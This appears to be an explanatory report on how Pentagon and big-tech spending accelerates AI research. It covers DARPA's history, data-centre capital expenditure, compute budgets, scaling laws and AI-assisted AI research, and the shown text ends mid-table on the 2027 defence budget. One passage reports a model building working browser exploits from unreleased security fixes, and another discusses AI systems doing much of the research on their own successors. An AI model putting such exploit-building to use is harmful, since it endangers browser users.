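# How the Pentagon and large technology firms speed up AI research, and whether safety work can keep pace

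## Who pays for AI research, and how the money is counted

Most of the money for artificial intelligence (AI) research in the United States comes from a few large technology companies and from the AI developers that they and other investors finance. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025, spends less. It funds some research directly and buys AI systems from companies, and it wants the newest systems quickly.

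Faster progress leaves less time to check the results. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest yearly survey of the field, technical progress is advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating, governing and adopting AI. The open questions are who sets the speed of AI research and whether safety work can match it.

### Two kinds of speed, and the work of safety

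Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build them with compute, the computing power used to train models, run experiments or serve users. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computation, a developer can do twice as much on the same machines. Researchers therefore also use the term effective compute, which is compute multiplied by such gains in efficiency.

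Research pace is how fast AI capabilities improve, while adoption pace is how fast an organisation puts existing AI to use. If the Army gives every clerk a chatbot that came out last year, it speeds up adoption but does not directly speed up research. The contract can still speed up research indirectly if the supplier spends the revenue on its next model, or if investors give the supplier more money because of the contract. The share of the money that ends up funding research varies a lot from one contract to another.

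Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations before or after a release, which test for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards. A bad result calls for a mitigation, which is a measure that lowers the risk, such as a safeguard, a limit on access or a delay. Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different abilities require before the company trains or releases a model. Armed forces have an older practice called operational testing, in which the people who will use a system try it under realistic conditions.

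Besides testing models, safety work has to address the research problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety can therefore fall behind because testers are still working on one model when the next comes out, or because they finish on time but find a fault that nobody yet knows how to fix.

### What a budget figure means

A headline about billions for military AI can refer to several different sums. One is the president's request to Congress. Another is the amount in an authorization, by which Congress permits a programme. A third is an appropriation, the only one of the three that gives an agency money to spend. Congress sometimes adds money through reconciliation, a separate budget bill outside the yearly appropriations. Pentagon papers list this money as "mandatory" funding.

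Budget figures can differ widely even before Congress votes. A budget submission from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 1988) recorded $779.5 million as the agency's actual figure for fiscal 1987. For fiscal 1989, it cut the $935.0 million in the president's earlier budget by $149.2 million, to $785.8 million. The earlier figure was 19% higher than the revised one.

DARPA, the Pentagon body closest to research, pays universities and companies for high-risk work that may take years to prove useful. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which began work in 2022, tries to get data tools and AI into use across the department. The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, looks for commercial products that could serve the armed forces and pays companies to adapt them. Money for the last two offices mostly affects adoption.

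The budget account that money comes from matters as much as the office that spends it. Operations accounts pay for the daily running of the forces, which can include software subscriptions. Research and development accounts pay for new science, but also for designing and testing new equipment, so a university study of machine learning and the final engineering of an aircraft's radar can both count as "research and development". *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the Pentagon's numbering for these categories: 6.1 is research, 6.2 exploratory development, 6.3 advanced development, 6.4 engineering development, 6.5 management and support, and 6.6 an emergency fund.

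Much more of the money is for engineering. The president's request for fiscal 2019 included $43.5 billion for military systems development, compared with $13.7 billion for Pentagon science and technology and $3.4 billion for DARPA, according to slides by DARPA (2018).

Company accounts need similar care. Research and development expense covers the year's cost of research, including researchers' pay. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI means mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years as depreciation. The same chips can train a new model and later answer customers' questions, so capital expenditure is a poor measure of how much research a company does, though a fair one of how much it could do. Adding capital expenditure to research expense would count some costs twice, because research expense already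 includes depreciation on the machines that researchers use.

Investors' stakes in AI companies are another quantity. Quartz, drawing on Stanford's data, put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but warned that the Chinese figure leaves out a lot of state money. Chinese government guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000, but that total covers a quarter of a century, so it isn't comparable with a yearly figure.

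### DARPA builds a field, then narrows it

AI research began with private money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where AI's founders tried to set an agenda. Researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM supported much of the earliest work. IBM then lost interest, and an internal report of about 1960 opposed broad support for AI.

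By then, the Air Force was already financing almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, through its think tank, the RAND Corporation. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to create the agency that became DARPA. Its purpose, according to DARPA (2015), was to make the country "the initiator and not the victim of strategic technological surprises".

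In 1962 the agency opened an Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, and AI research grew from a few small projects into a discipline. According to the National Research Council, DARPA provided most of the US support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. The money went mainly to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon University), Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute. Project MAC at MIT had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

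Recipients of DARPA's grants had great freedom in how they used them. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, recalled, "That was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Roland and Shiman also record the objection that a few centres took the best people and equipment, and that ideas those centres disliked had little chance elsewhere. Concentration in AI research is therefore older than today's technology companies. In the 1960s it came from the price of mainframe computers and the habits of one government office.

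Easy funding for AI research ended during the Vietnam War. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a military function. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's research council, and the Pentagon responded by setting up a panel to examine DARPA's AI programme.

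George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, asked six questions of anyone who wanted his approval, including what would count as success and how he would know the work was making progress. By his own account, AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people and ask nothing, and he replied that this was irresponsible.

It is only partly right to call this a period of cuts, as writers on AI often do. Basic research fell from about 60% of spending by DARPA's computing office at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the fiscal 1980 budget, with the rest going to applied research. Heilmeier held the office's total budget flat while inflation was high, so its purchasing power fell. Even so, the National Research Council found that the tightening that began around 1969 hardly reduced funding for the three big university laboratories. Researchers did lose much of their say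 over what to study, and robotics lost funding.

Speech research shows how such a cut could happen. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to software that could understand continuous speech. HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled beforehand how to run the tests, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without the planned five-year sequel. IBM continued the work, and two former Carnegie Mellon students later founded Dragon Systems on methods they had developed at the university. When DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

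As commercial computing grew, the federal government's share of funding for US computer research fell from about two-thirds in the 1950s to half in 1965, a quarter in the mid-1970s and 15% in 1979, by Roland and Shiman's figures. Universities still got the vast majority of their computing research funds from the federal government, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999).

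### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason by advancing chips, computer designs and AI software together. War on the Rocks describes the plan as a pyramid, with microelectronics and other infrastructure at the bottom and AI at the top. Japan had announced a rival programme in 1981, and members of Congress worried about losing the lead.

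Two officials wanted different things from it. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, hoped to build a broad base of technology and see which uses became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for that. He centred the proposal on three military applications: a driverless land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Congress provided the money, and federal support for AI research rose steeply. The National Research Council gives these totals, with Strategic Computing included:

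| Federal AI research funding | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research ($ million) | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86 |
| Applied research ($ million) | 61.5 | 170.5 | 188 |
| Total ($ million) | 105.6 | 252 | 274 |
| Pentagon share of basic research | 73% | 71% | 59% |
| Pentagon share of applied research | 92% | 94% | 95% |

The Pentagon supplied more than four-fifths of federal AI money at both the start and end of this period. Funding for basic research nearly doubled, while funding for applied research tripled. About 60% of the Strategic Computing funds went to industry.

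According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell and $13.2 million to Lockheed for the pilot's assistant. Each company was willing to pay half the development costs because it expected an advantage in bidding for the next fighter aircraft. In March 1988, Lockheed's system handled a stuck fuel valve and drew up a new mission plan in a simulated cockpit. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, which the planners had expected, and they were counting on faster computers. The Air Force was pleased enough to ask for a version it could fly within three years, but the project never produced one, and by about 1991 it was clear that the project would end.

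The driverless vehicle also missed its goals, but the Navy received two planning systems that worked. Speech recognition met or beat its targets, while computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules in a narrow field) fell short. Roland and Shiman report, without endorsing it, a claim that one logistics program, which grew out of the initiative, helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the initiative had spent on AI. DARPA quietly dropped the aim of machine intelligence and moved on to high-performance computing, and Congress never asked for a full account.

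Roland and Shiman are unusually well placed to judge Strategic Computing and not especially friendly to DARPA, which commissioned their history and then withdrew its support before they had finished. They conclude that the initiative spent its money about as well as any government research programme, and that it failed because nobody can schedule an invention. The engineers of the Apollo moon programme could assemble parts that existed or were within reach, whereas Strategic Computing had to connect parts that did not exist yet. When work on computer vision stalled, so did the vehicle that depended on it.

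Companies competing to sell personal computers, which most of DARPA's computer scientists had regarded with contempt, eventually spent far more on research and development than the agency's billion dollars.

### From prize races to Project Maven

DARPA's later efforts relied more on other people's money. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, fastest. According to DARPA, none of the fifteen finalists finished, so the agency kept the prize. It doubled the sum for a second race in October 2005, which five vehicles completed. The winning team, from Stanford, was led by Sebastian Thrun, who went on to start Google's driverless car project, now the company Waymo. A prize costs the government little if everyone fails, because the teams and their sponsors pay most of the expenses. The increase from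 no finishers to five in about a year and a half suggests that a prize can also move a field quickly, but commercial development afterwards took large sums of private money and many more years.

DARPA was still paying for research, and in September 2018 it announced a $2 billion campaign for the next generation of AI (DARPA, 2018). By then, however, the Pentagon had begun looking to technology companies for systems it could use immediately.

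In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to bring commercial AI into military intelligence. The first job was to pick out objects in drone video, which image-recognition software could already do reasonably well. Google became the main industry partner, but thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided to leave the project. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a forerunner of the usage policies in which AI suppliers now list forbidden uses.

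The protest did not stop Maven. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, quickly took over Google's contract. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, is now a command platform that the military uses in many targeting operations. Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the government, although taxpayers' money went into developing it.

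Toh and Mullins see this as the latest step in a shift that began in the late 1970s, when the government started to hand technology development to private firms and let its own skills decline. Their opinion piece argues that the government should rebuild its capacity to develop and oversee military AI. But the contrast with the 1960s is real enough, since Licklider's office had paid to create a field, while Maven's managers were customers who wanted faster adoption.

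### How industry overtook government and universities

The Pentagon went to companies because they had the people and the computers. The figures below come from Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. Most of the change they show happened within about fifteen years.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, by first employer | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
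| Papers at leading AI conferences (at least one company co-author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best results on 20 benchmarks (alone or with universities) | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies also hired professors away from US computer science departments. By the end of the period Brookings covers, they were hiring eight times as many as in 2006. In image recognition, industry's models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and their number is a rough guide to the compute behind it. Academic researchers could not get as much computing power as they wanted. Canada's national research computing platform, for example, could meet only about 20% of the demand for AI chips.

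Money explains most of the gap. US federal agencies outside defence allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021. Google spent roughly that much on a single laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019. DARPA's entire $2 billion campaign, spread over several years, was modest by comparison. Neil Thompson, an MIT research scientist who worked on the figures, told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

Basic research and product development are harder to separate in AI than in many sciences, where universities could have accepted this and kept to basic research while companies developed products. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was an advance in basic research, and companies built it into their products almost at once. Whoever pays for the large models therefore also has a strong influence on the science. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023)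 reports that industry accounted for almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs, and that papers with company authors were cited about twice as often as others.

The newest counts show industry further ahead in building models. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation, so the share covers only prominent models. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mostly in large companies' data centres.

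Universities wrote 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 and industry 11.5%, although industry's share was about a quarter in the United States. Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, those from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This may be because companies now publish less of what they learn, but citation counts alone cannot confirm this. New PhDs may also be shifting toward academia. According to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford's survey, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia. If that holds, universities will have more researchers, but not necessarily the compute to train a frontier model.

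Companies dominate the building of frontier models, while most published AI research still comes from elsewhere. This split matters for safety because outsiders can check only what developers let them see. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. For several of the largest, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they no longer disclose the size of the model or its training data. Brookings warned that academics who can neither access companies' systems nor build their own would struggle to work out why a commercial model goes wrong.

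## How technology firms' spending speeds up AI research

Technology firms spend much of their AI money on data centres and the chips inside them. Researchers use part of this capacity to run experiments and train new models, and customers use the rest. Money from customers and investors then pays for a larger budget the next year. Some of the money goes to other uses at each stage, so doubling the spending does not double the speed of research.

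### Spending on data centres in 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta together expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the four companies' forecasts, which rose sharply between January and July and then levelled off. Microsoft's January figure is an estimate.

| Forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | January | July | October |
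|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That is over $2 billion a day, about what DARPA promised in 2018 for its whole multi-year AI campaign. Microsoft lowered its forecast in October because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, not because it wanted less capacity.

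Other totals for the same year are higher because they count more items. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data company FactSet of nearly $800 billion, including finance leases and customers' prepayments. Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter.

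Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for about six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. A company can therefore put several generations of chips into the same building, but it has to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier.

Much of the next few years' spending is already under contract. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect higher capital expenditure in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined total will probably reach $1 trillion that year.

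### How much of the computing power goes to research

The developers of frontier models neither own nor use most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably more than a million, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

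Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it said around half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies and serves Google's own models to business customers. Meta used many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its platforms. Epoch AI concluded that the three independent developers and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. It describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work, especially those for Google and Meta.

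A developer then divides its compute between research and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Epoch AI has worked out the split for three companies:

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
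| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock listing documents. Anthropic's figures are less certain. Epoch AI took its revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40% from press reports, and counted the remaining 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic's accounts have since confirmed that research takes the larger share of its compute spending. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. The research share is high for a company whose sales were growing so quickly, and it means that much of Anthropic's extra computing power has gone into new models.

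The training run that produces a finished model accounts for a small share of research compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of each final run by dividing its number of calculations by the speed that chips reach in practice, then multiplying the resulting hours of chip time by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final runs came to 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These estimates have wide ranges, and MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% if the training of its video models is excluded.

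The rest of the research budget pays for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Researchers try a new method on a small model first, because a failure there costs little. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so they test promising methods at larger sizes before committing to a final run. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run accounts for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending.

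Suppose a developer divided its compute spending as Anthropic did in 2025, and the research share of that spending as OpenAI did in 2024. Out of each dollar, 40 cents would go to serving users, about 54 cents to experiments and other research, and about six cents to training the models it releases. The combination is artificial, but it fairly illustrates why money speeds up research. A richer developer can train a bigger model and also test many more ideas before deciding which model to train.

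A follower should be able to skip some of those tests by copying what worked. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. Either way, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The leaders' spending on experiments therefore also speeds up progress at other companies.

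### From customers to the next budget

Anthropic had revenue of only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it took in $17 billion, 47% more than the $11.6 billion of the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its quarterly operating expenses rose even faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

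The company has responded by committing to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is around thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plan depends on investors and on sales continuing to grow very quickly. In November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees, or about 7% of the commitments.

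OpenAI relies more heavily on investors. Its revenue rose by nearly half from the second quarter to the third, to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, but the figures leave out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

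Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare because Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This difference explains some confusion in the autumn, when OpenAI reported annualized revenue (recent revenue extended over a full year) of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) points out that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before. Sources told Axios that the higher figure had included partners' sales in full.

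Much of what developers spend returns to the technology giants. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts. Cloud companies use such income from developers to justify building more data centres. As long as customers and investors keep paying, each round of spending supports a larger one. If either group paid less, it would affect both developers and their suppliers.

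### Scaling laws and effective compute

Developers spend this much because they can predict part of what they will get. A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources that go into training a model and the model's error. For a language model, the error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential version in 2020, in which loss falls as a power of compute:

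loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The next 11% takes another tenfold increase. Halving the loss by this route alone would take about a million times as much compute (2^20). The relation holds only if developers also increase the size of the model and the amount of data in suitable proportions, and later work has revised the numbers. It covers only prediction error and does not predict gains in useful skills, which can be large even when the error falls slightly.

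If compute were the only source of improvement, progress at this price would soon become unaffordable. Better methods offset part of the cost, and their gains multiply with the growth in compute:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months amounts to a nearly threefold gain in efficiency a year. The estimate used models from 2012 to 2023, so the current rate may differ.

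With these numbers, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3), doubling about every four months. Uncertainty about methods, the second factor, affects this result more than uncertainty about chips. If the requirement halves only every 14 months, efficiency grows 1.8-fold a year and effective compute 4.5-fold. If it halves every five months, efficiency grows 5.3-fold a year and effective compute 13-fold.

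The 2.5-fold figure covers new chips sold in a quarter, not all the chips in use or the compute used for training. Total capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), though the latest annual increase was 2.6-fold by the measure in Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Many of those chips are used to serve users or for work unrelated to frontier models. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown even faster, by about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six (Epoch AI).

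Training compute can grow faster than chip sales if developers take a larger share of the world's chips or run them for longer on one model. At the fivefold rate, effective compute for training grows about 15-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold. The higher figure would fit the largest models of recent years better than the one based on chip sales, but training compute cannot outpace chip sales indefinitely, because developers cannot use more chips than exist.

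Growth in chip sales has slowed. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in sales.

### AI systems that work on AI research

Developers also use their models to build the next ones. A model can write the code for an experiment, find a fault in a training run, or propose a method to test. If this makes researchers more productive, better models arrive sooner and can help more with building their successors. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI does most of the research on its own successors.

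AI already plays a large part in the daily work of AI companies. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the production code Anthropic merges goes through Claude, and that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks by themselves, has recently doubled about every month, based on the prices outside customers would pay. That growth has to slow down, because a year of it would be a 4,096-fold increase.

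*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, describes "closing the loop" as the core of the company's business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not close this loop.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters in its Q3.5 Timelines Update now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

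That evidence has limits. One company may not be typical, and a current speed-up does not show how much faster research will become. The figures for code and agent use measure activity, which can rise without a matching rise in discoveries. For example, engineers with AI assistants may write code that nobody would have thought worth writing before. Companies that sell coding tools also have an incentive to show that their own staff rely on them.

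Research consists of several tasks, and the slow ones limit how much AI can speed up the whole. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/8, or 0.65, of its former time, so research speeds up by only about 1.5 times. Experiments are likely to be among the slow tasks because they need chips. If they already use most of a developer's research compute, programmers who write code faster may just wait longer to run them.

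Even a 1.5-fold speed-up would matter, though. If better methods normally triple efficiency in a year, a year of research at 1.5 times the speed would raise it about 5.2-fold (3^1.5). With chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would then rise 13-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold. This assumes that faster research turns into better methods at the same rate as before, which is the point in dispute. Good AI researchers might also choose experiments more wisely and so need fewer of them.

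The number of AI agents can also grow faster than the number of chips. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips suit this kind of work better. On balance, AI seems to be speeding up parts of AI research now, but the evidence for a loop that keeps accelerating without more people or chips is much weaker. Such a loop would leave less time for testing between models.

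### How quickly models are improving

Effective compute is an input, so the results of this spending have to be measured by what the models can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, finds how long skilled people need for each task, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks were in software, where a computer can check the answer, so the trend may not hold for messier work.

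Newer results show no sign of a slowdown. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was higher than expected from the earlier trend for reasoning models. A combined index is useful because developers find it harder to prepare for many tests than for one, but its points don't correspond to any simple measure of human work.

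In a controlled test, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser, for about $1,000 each. In another Epoch AI study, American adults recognised 71% of the images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as artificial, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

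Models of a given quality also become cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The range is wide because a skill that only the newest model has is expensive at first, then quickly drops in price. Lower prices bring in more users but reduce the income from existing ones. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

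These results show that capability has grown along with spending, but not how much of that growth was due to spending. Researchers got more compute, better methods and more help from AI at the same time, and each made the others more productive.

### What could slow it down

AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of the new demand comes from a few companies. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expected to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. For comparison, a large nuclear reactor supplies about one. Power supply has not stopped the growth yet. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre, measured by computing capacity, has doubled every seven months since August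 2024. But each doubling needs a bigger grid connection or a bigger private power plant, and both take longer to build than chips take to replace.

Chips are already scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. By May 2026, the rental price of AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Chipmakers are increasing supply. Broadcom, which builds Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters. When capacity is short, a developer has to choose between serving paying customers and running experiments that may bring in revenue later.

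The biggest AI developers have so far increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI put the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% at the end of 2025. If the two began with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's capacity tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. If the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, as a newer estimate has it, they would reach that share in a little over three years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chipmakers and cloud companies expanded. According to Epoch AI, fourfold growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

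Diminishing returns would then be harder to escape. Better methods and cheaper chips have so far spared developers the full cost that the scaling law implies. If good ideas also become harder to find, AI researchers will have to work faster just to maintain the current pace of progress.

Finance is the limit that has changed most in 2026. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion at the four big companies over the 12 months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Companies that used to pay for AI out of their profits now have to persuade lenders as well. They can borrow, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan".

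OpenAI is more exposed. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a stock-market listing until 2027 at the earliest. At the third-quarter rate it loses more than $40 billion a year, which it can sustain only while investors expect much larger revenue.

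In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. The accounts of Anthropic, the paper's example, support that view. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The accounts do not show that weaker developers could raise as much. A shortage of money would not stop research, however. If capital expenditure levelled off, companies would still add new and better chips for years, and researchers could keep finding better ways to use existing ones.

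## What the Pentagon spends on AI, and how much reaches research

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for national defence in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October. About $1.45 trillion was for the Pentagon, and most of the rest was for nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. The Pentagon's share was 44% more than the $1.01 trillion Congress enacted for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

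The parts of the Pentagon's request that concern AI most directly are $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control and $54.0 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. Together they total $112.5 billion, about 8% of the request. Most of this money would buy data centres and drones, and only $2.2 billion is for AI research. Three-quarters of the total depends on a separate bill that Congress has not passed.

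### Data centres, software, drones and research

Joint command and control means the software and networks that carry data from every service's sensors to commanders and weapons. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's guide, lists the main parts of the $58.5 billion:

| Part of the request | $ billion | What it would buy |
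|---|---|---|
| "Sovereign AI arsenal" | 46.0 | Data centres, chips and their operation |
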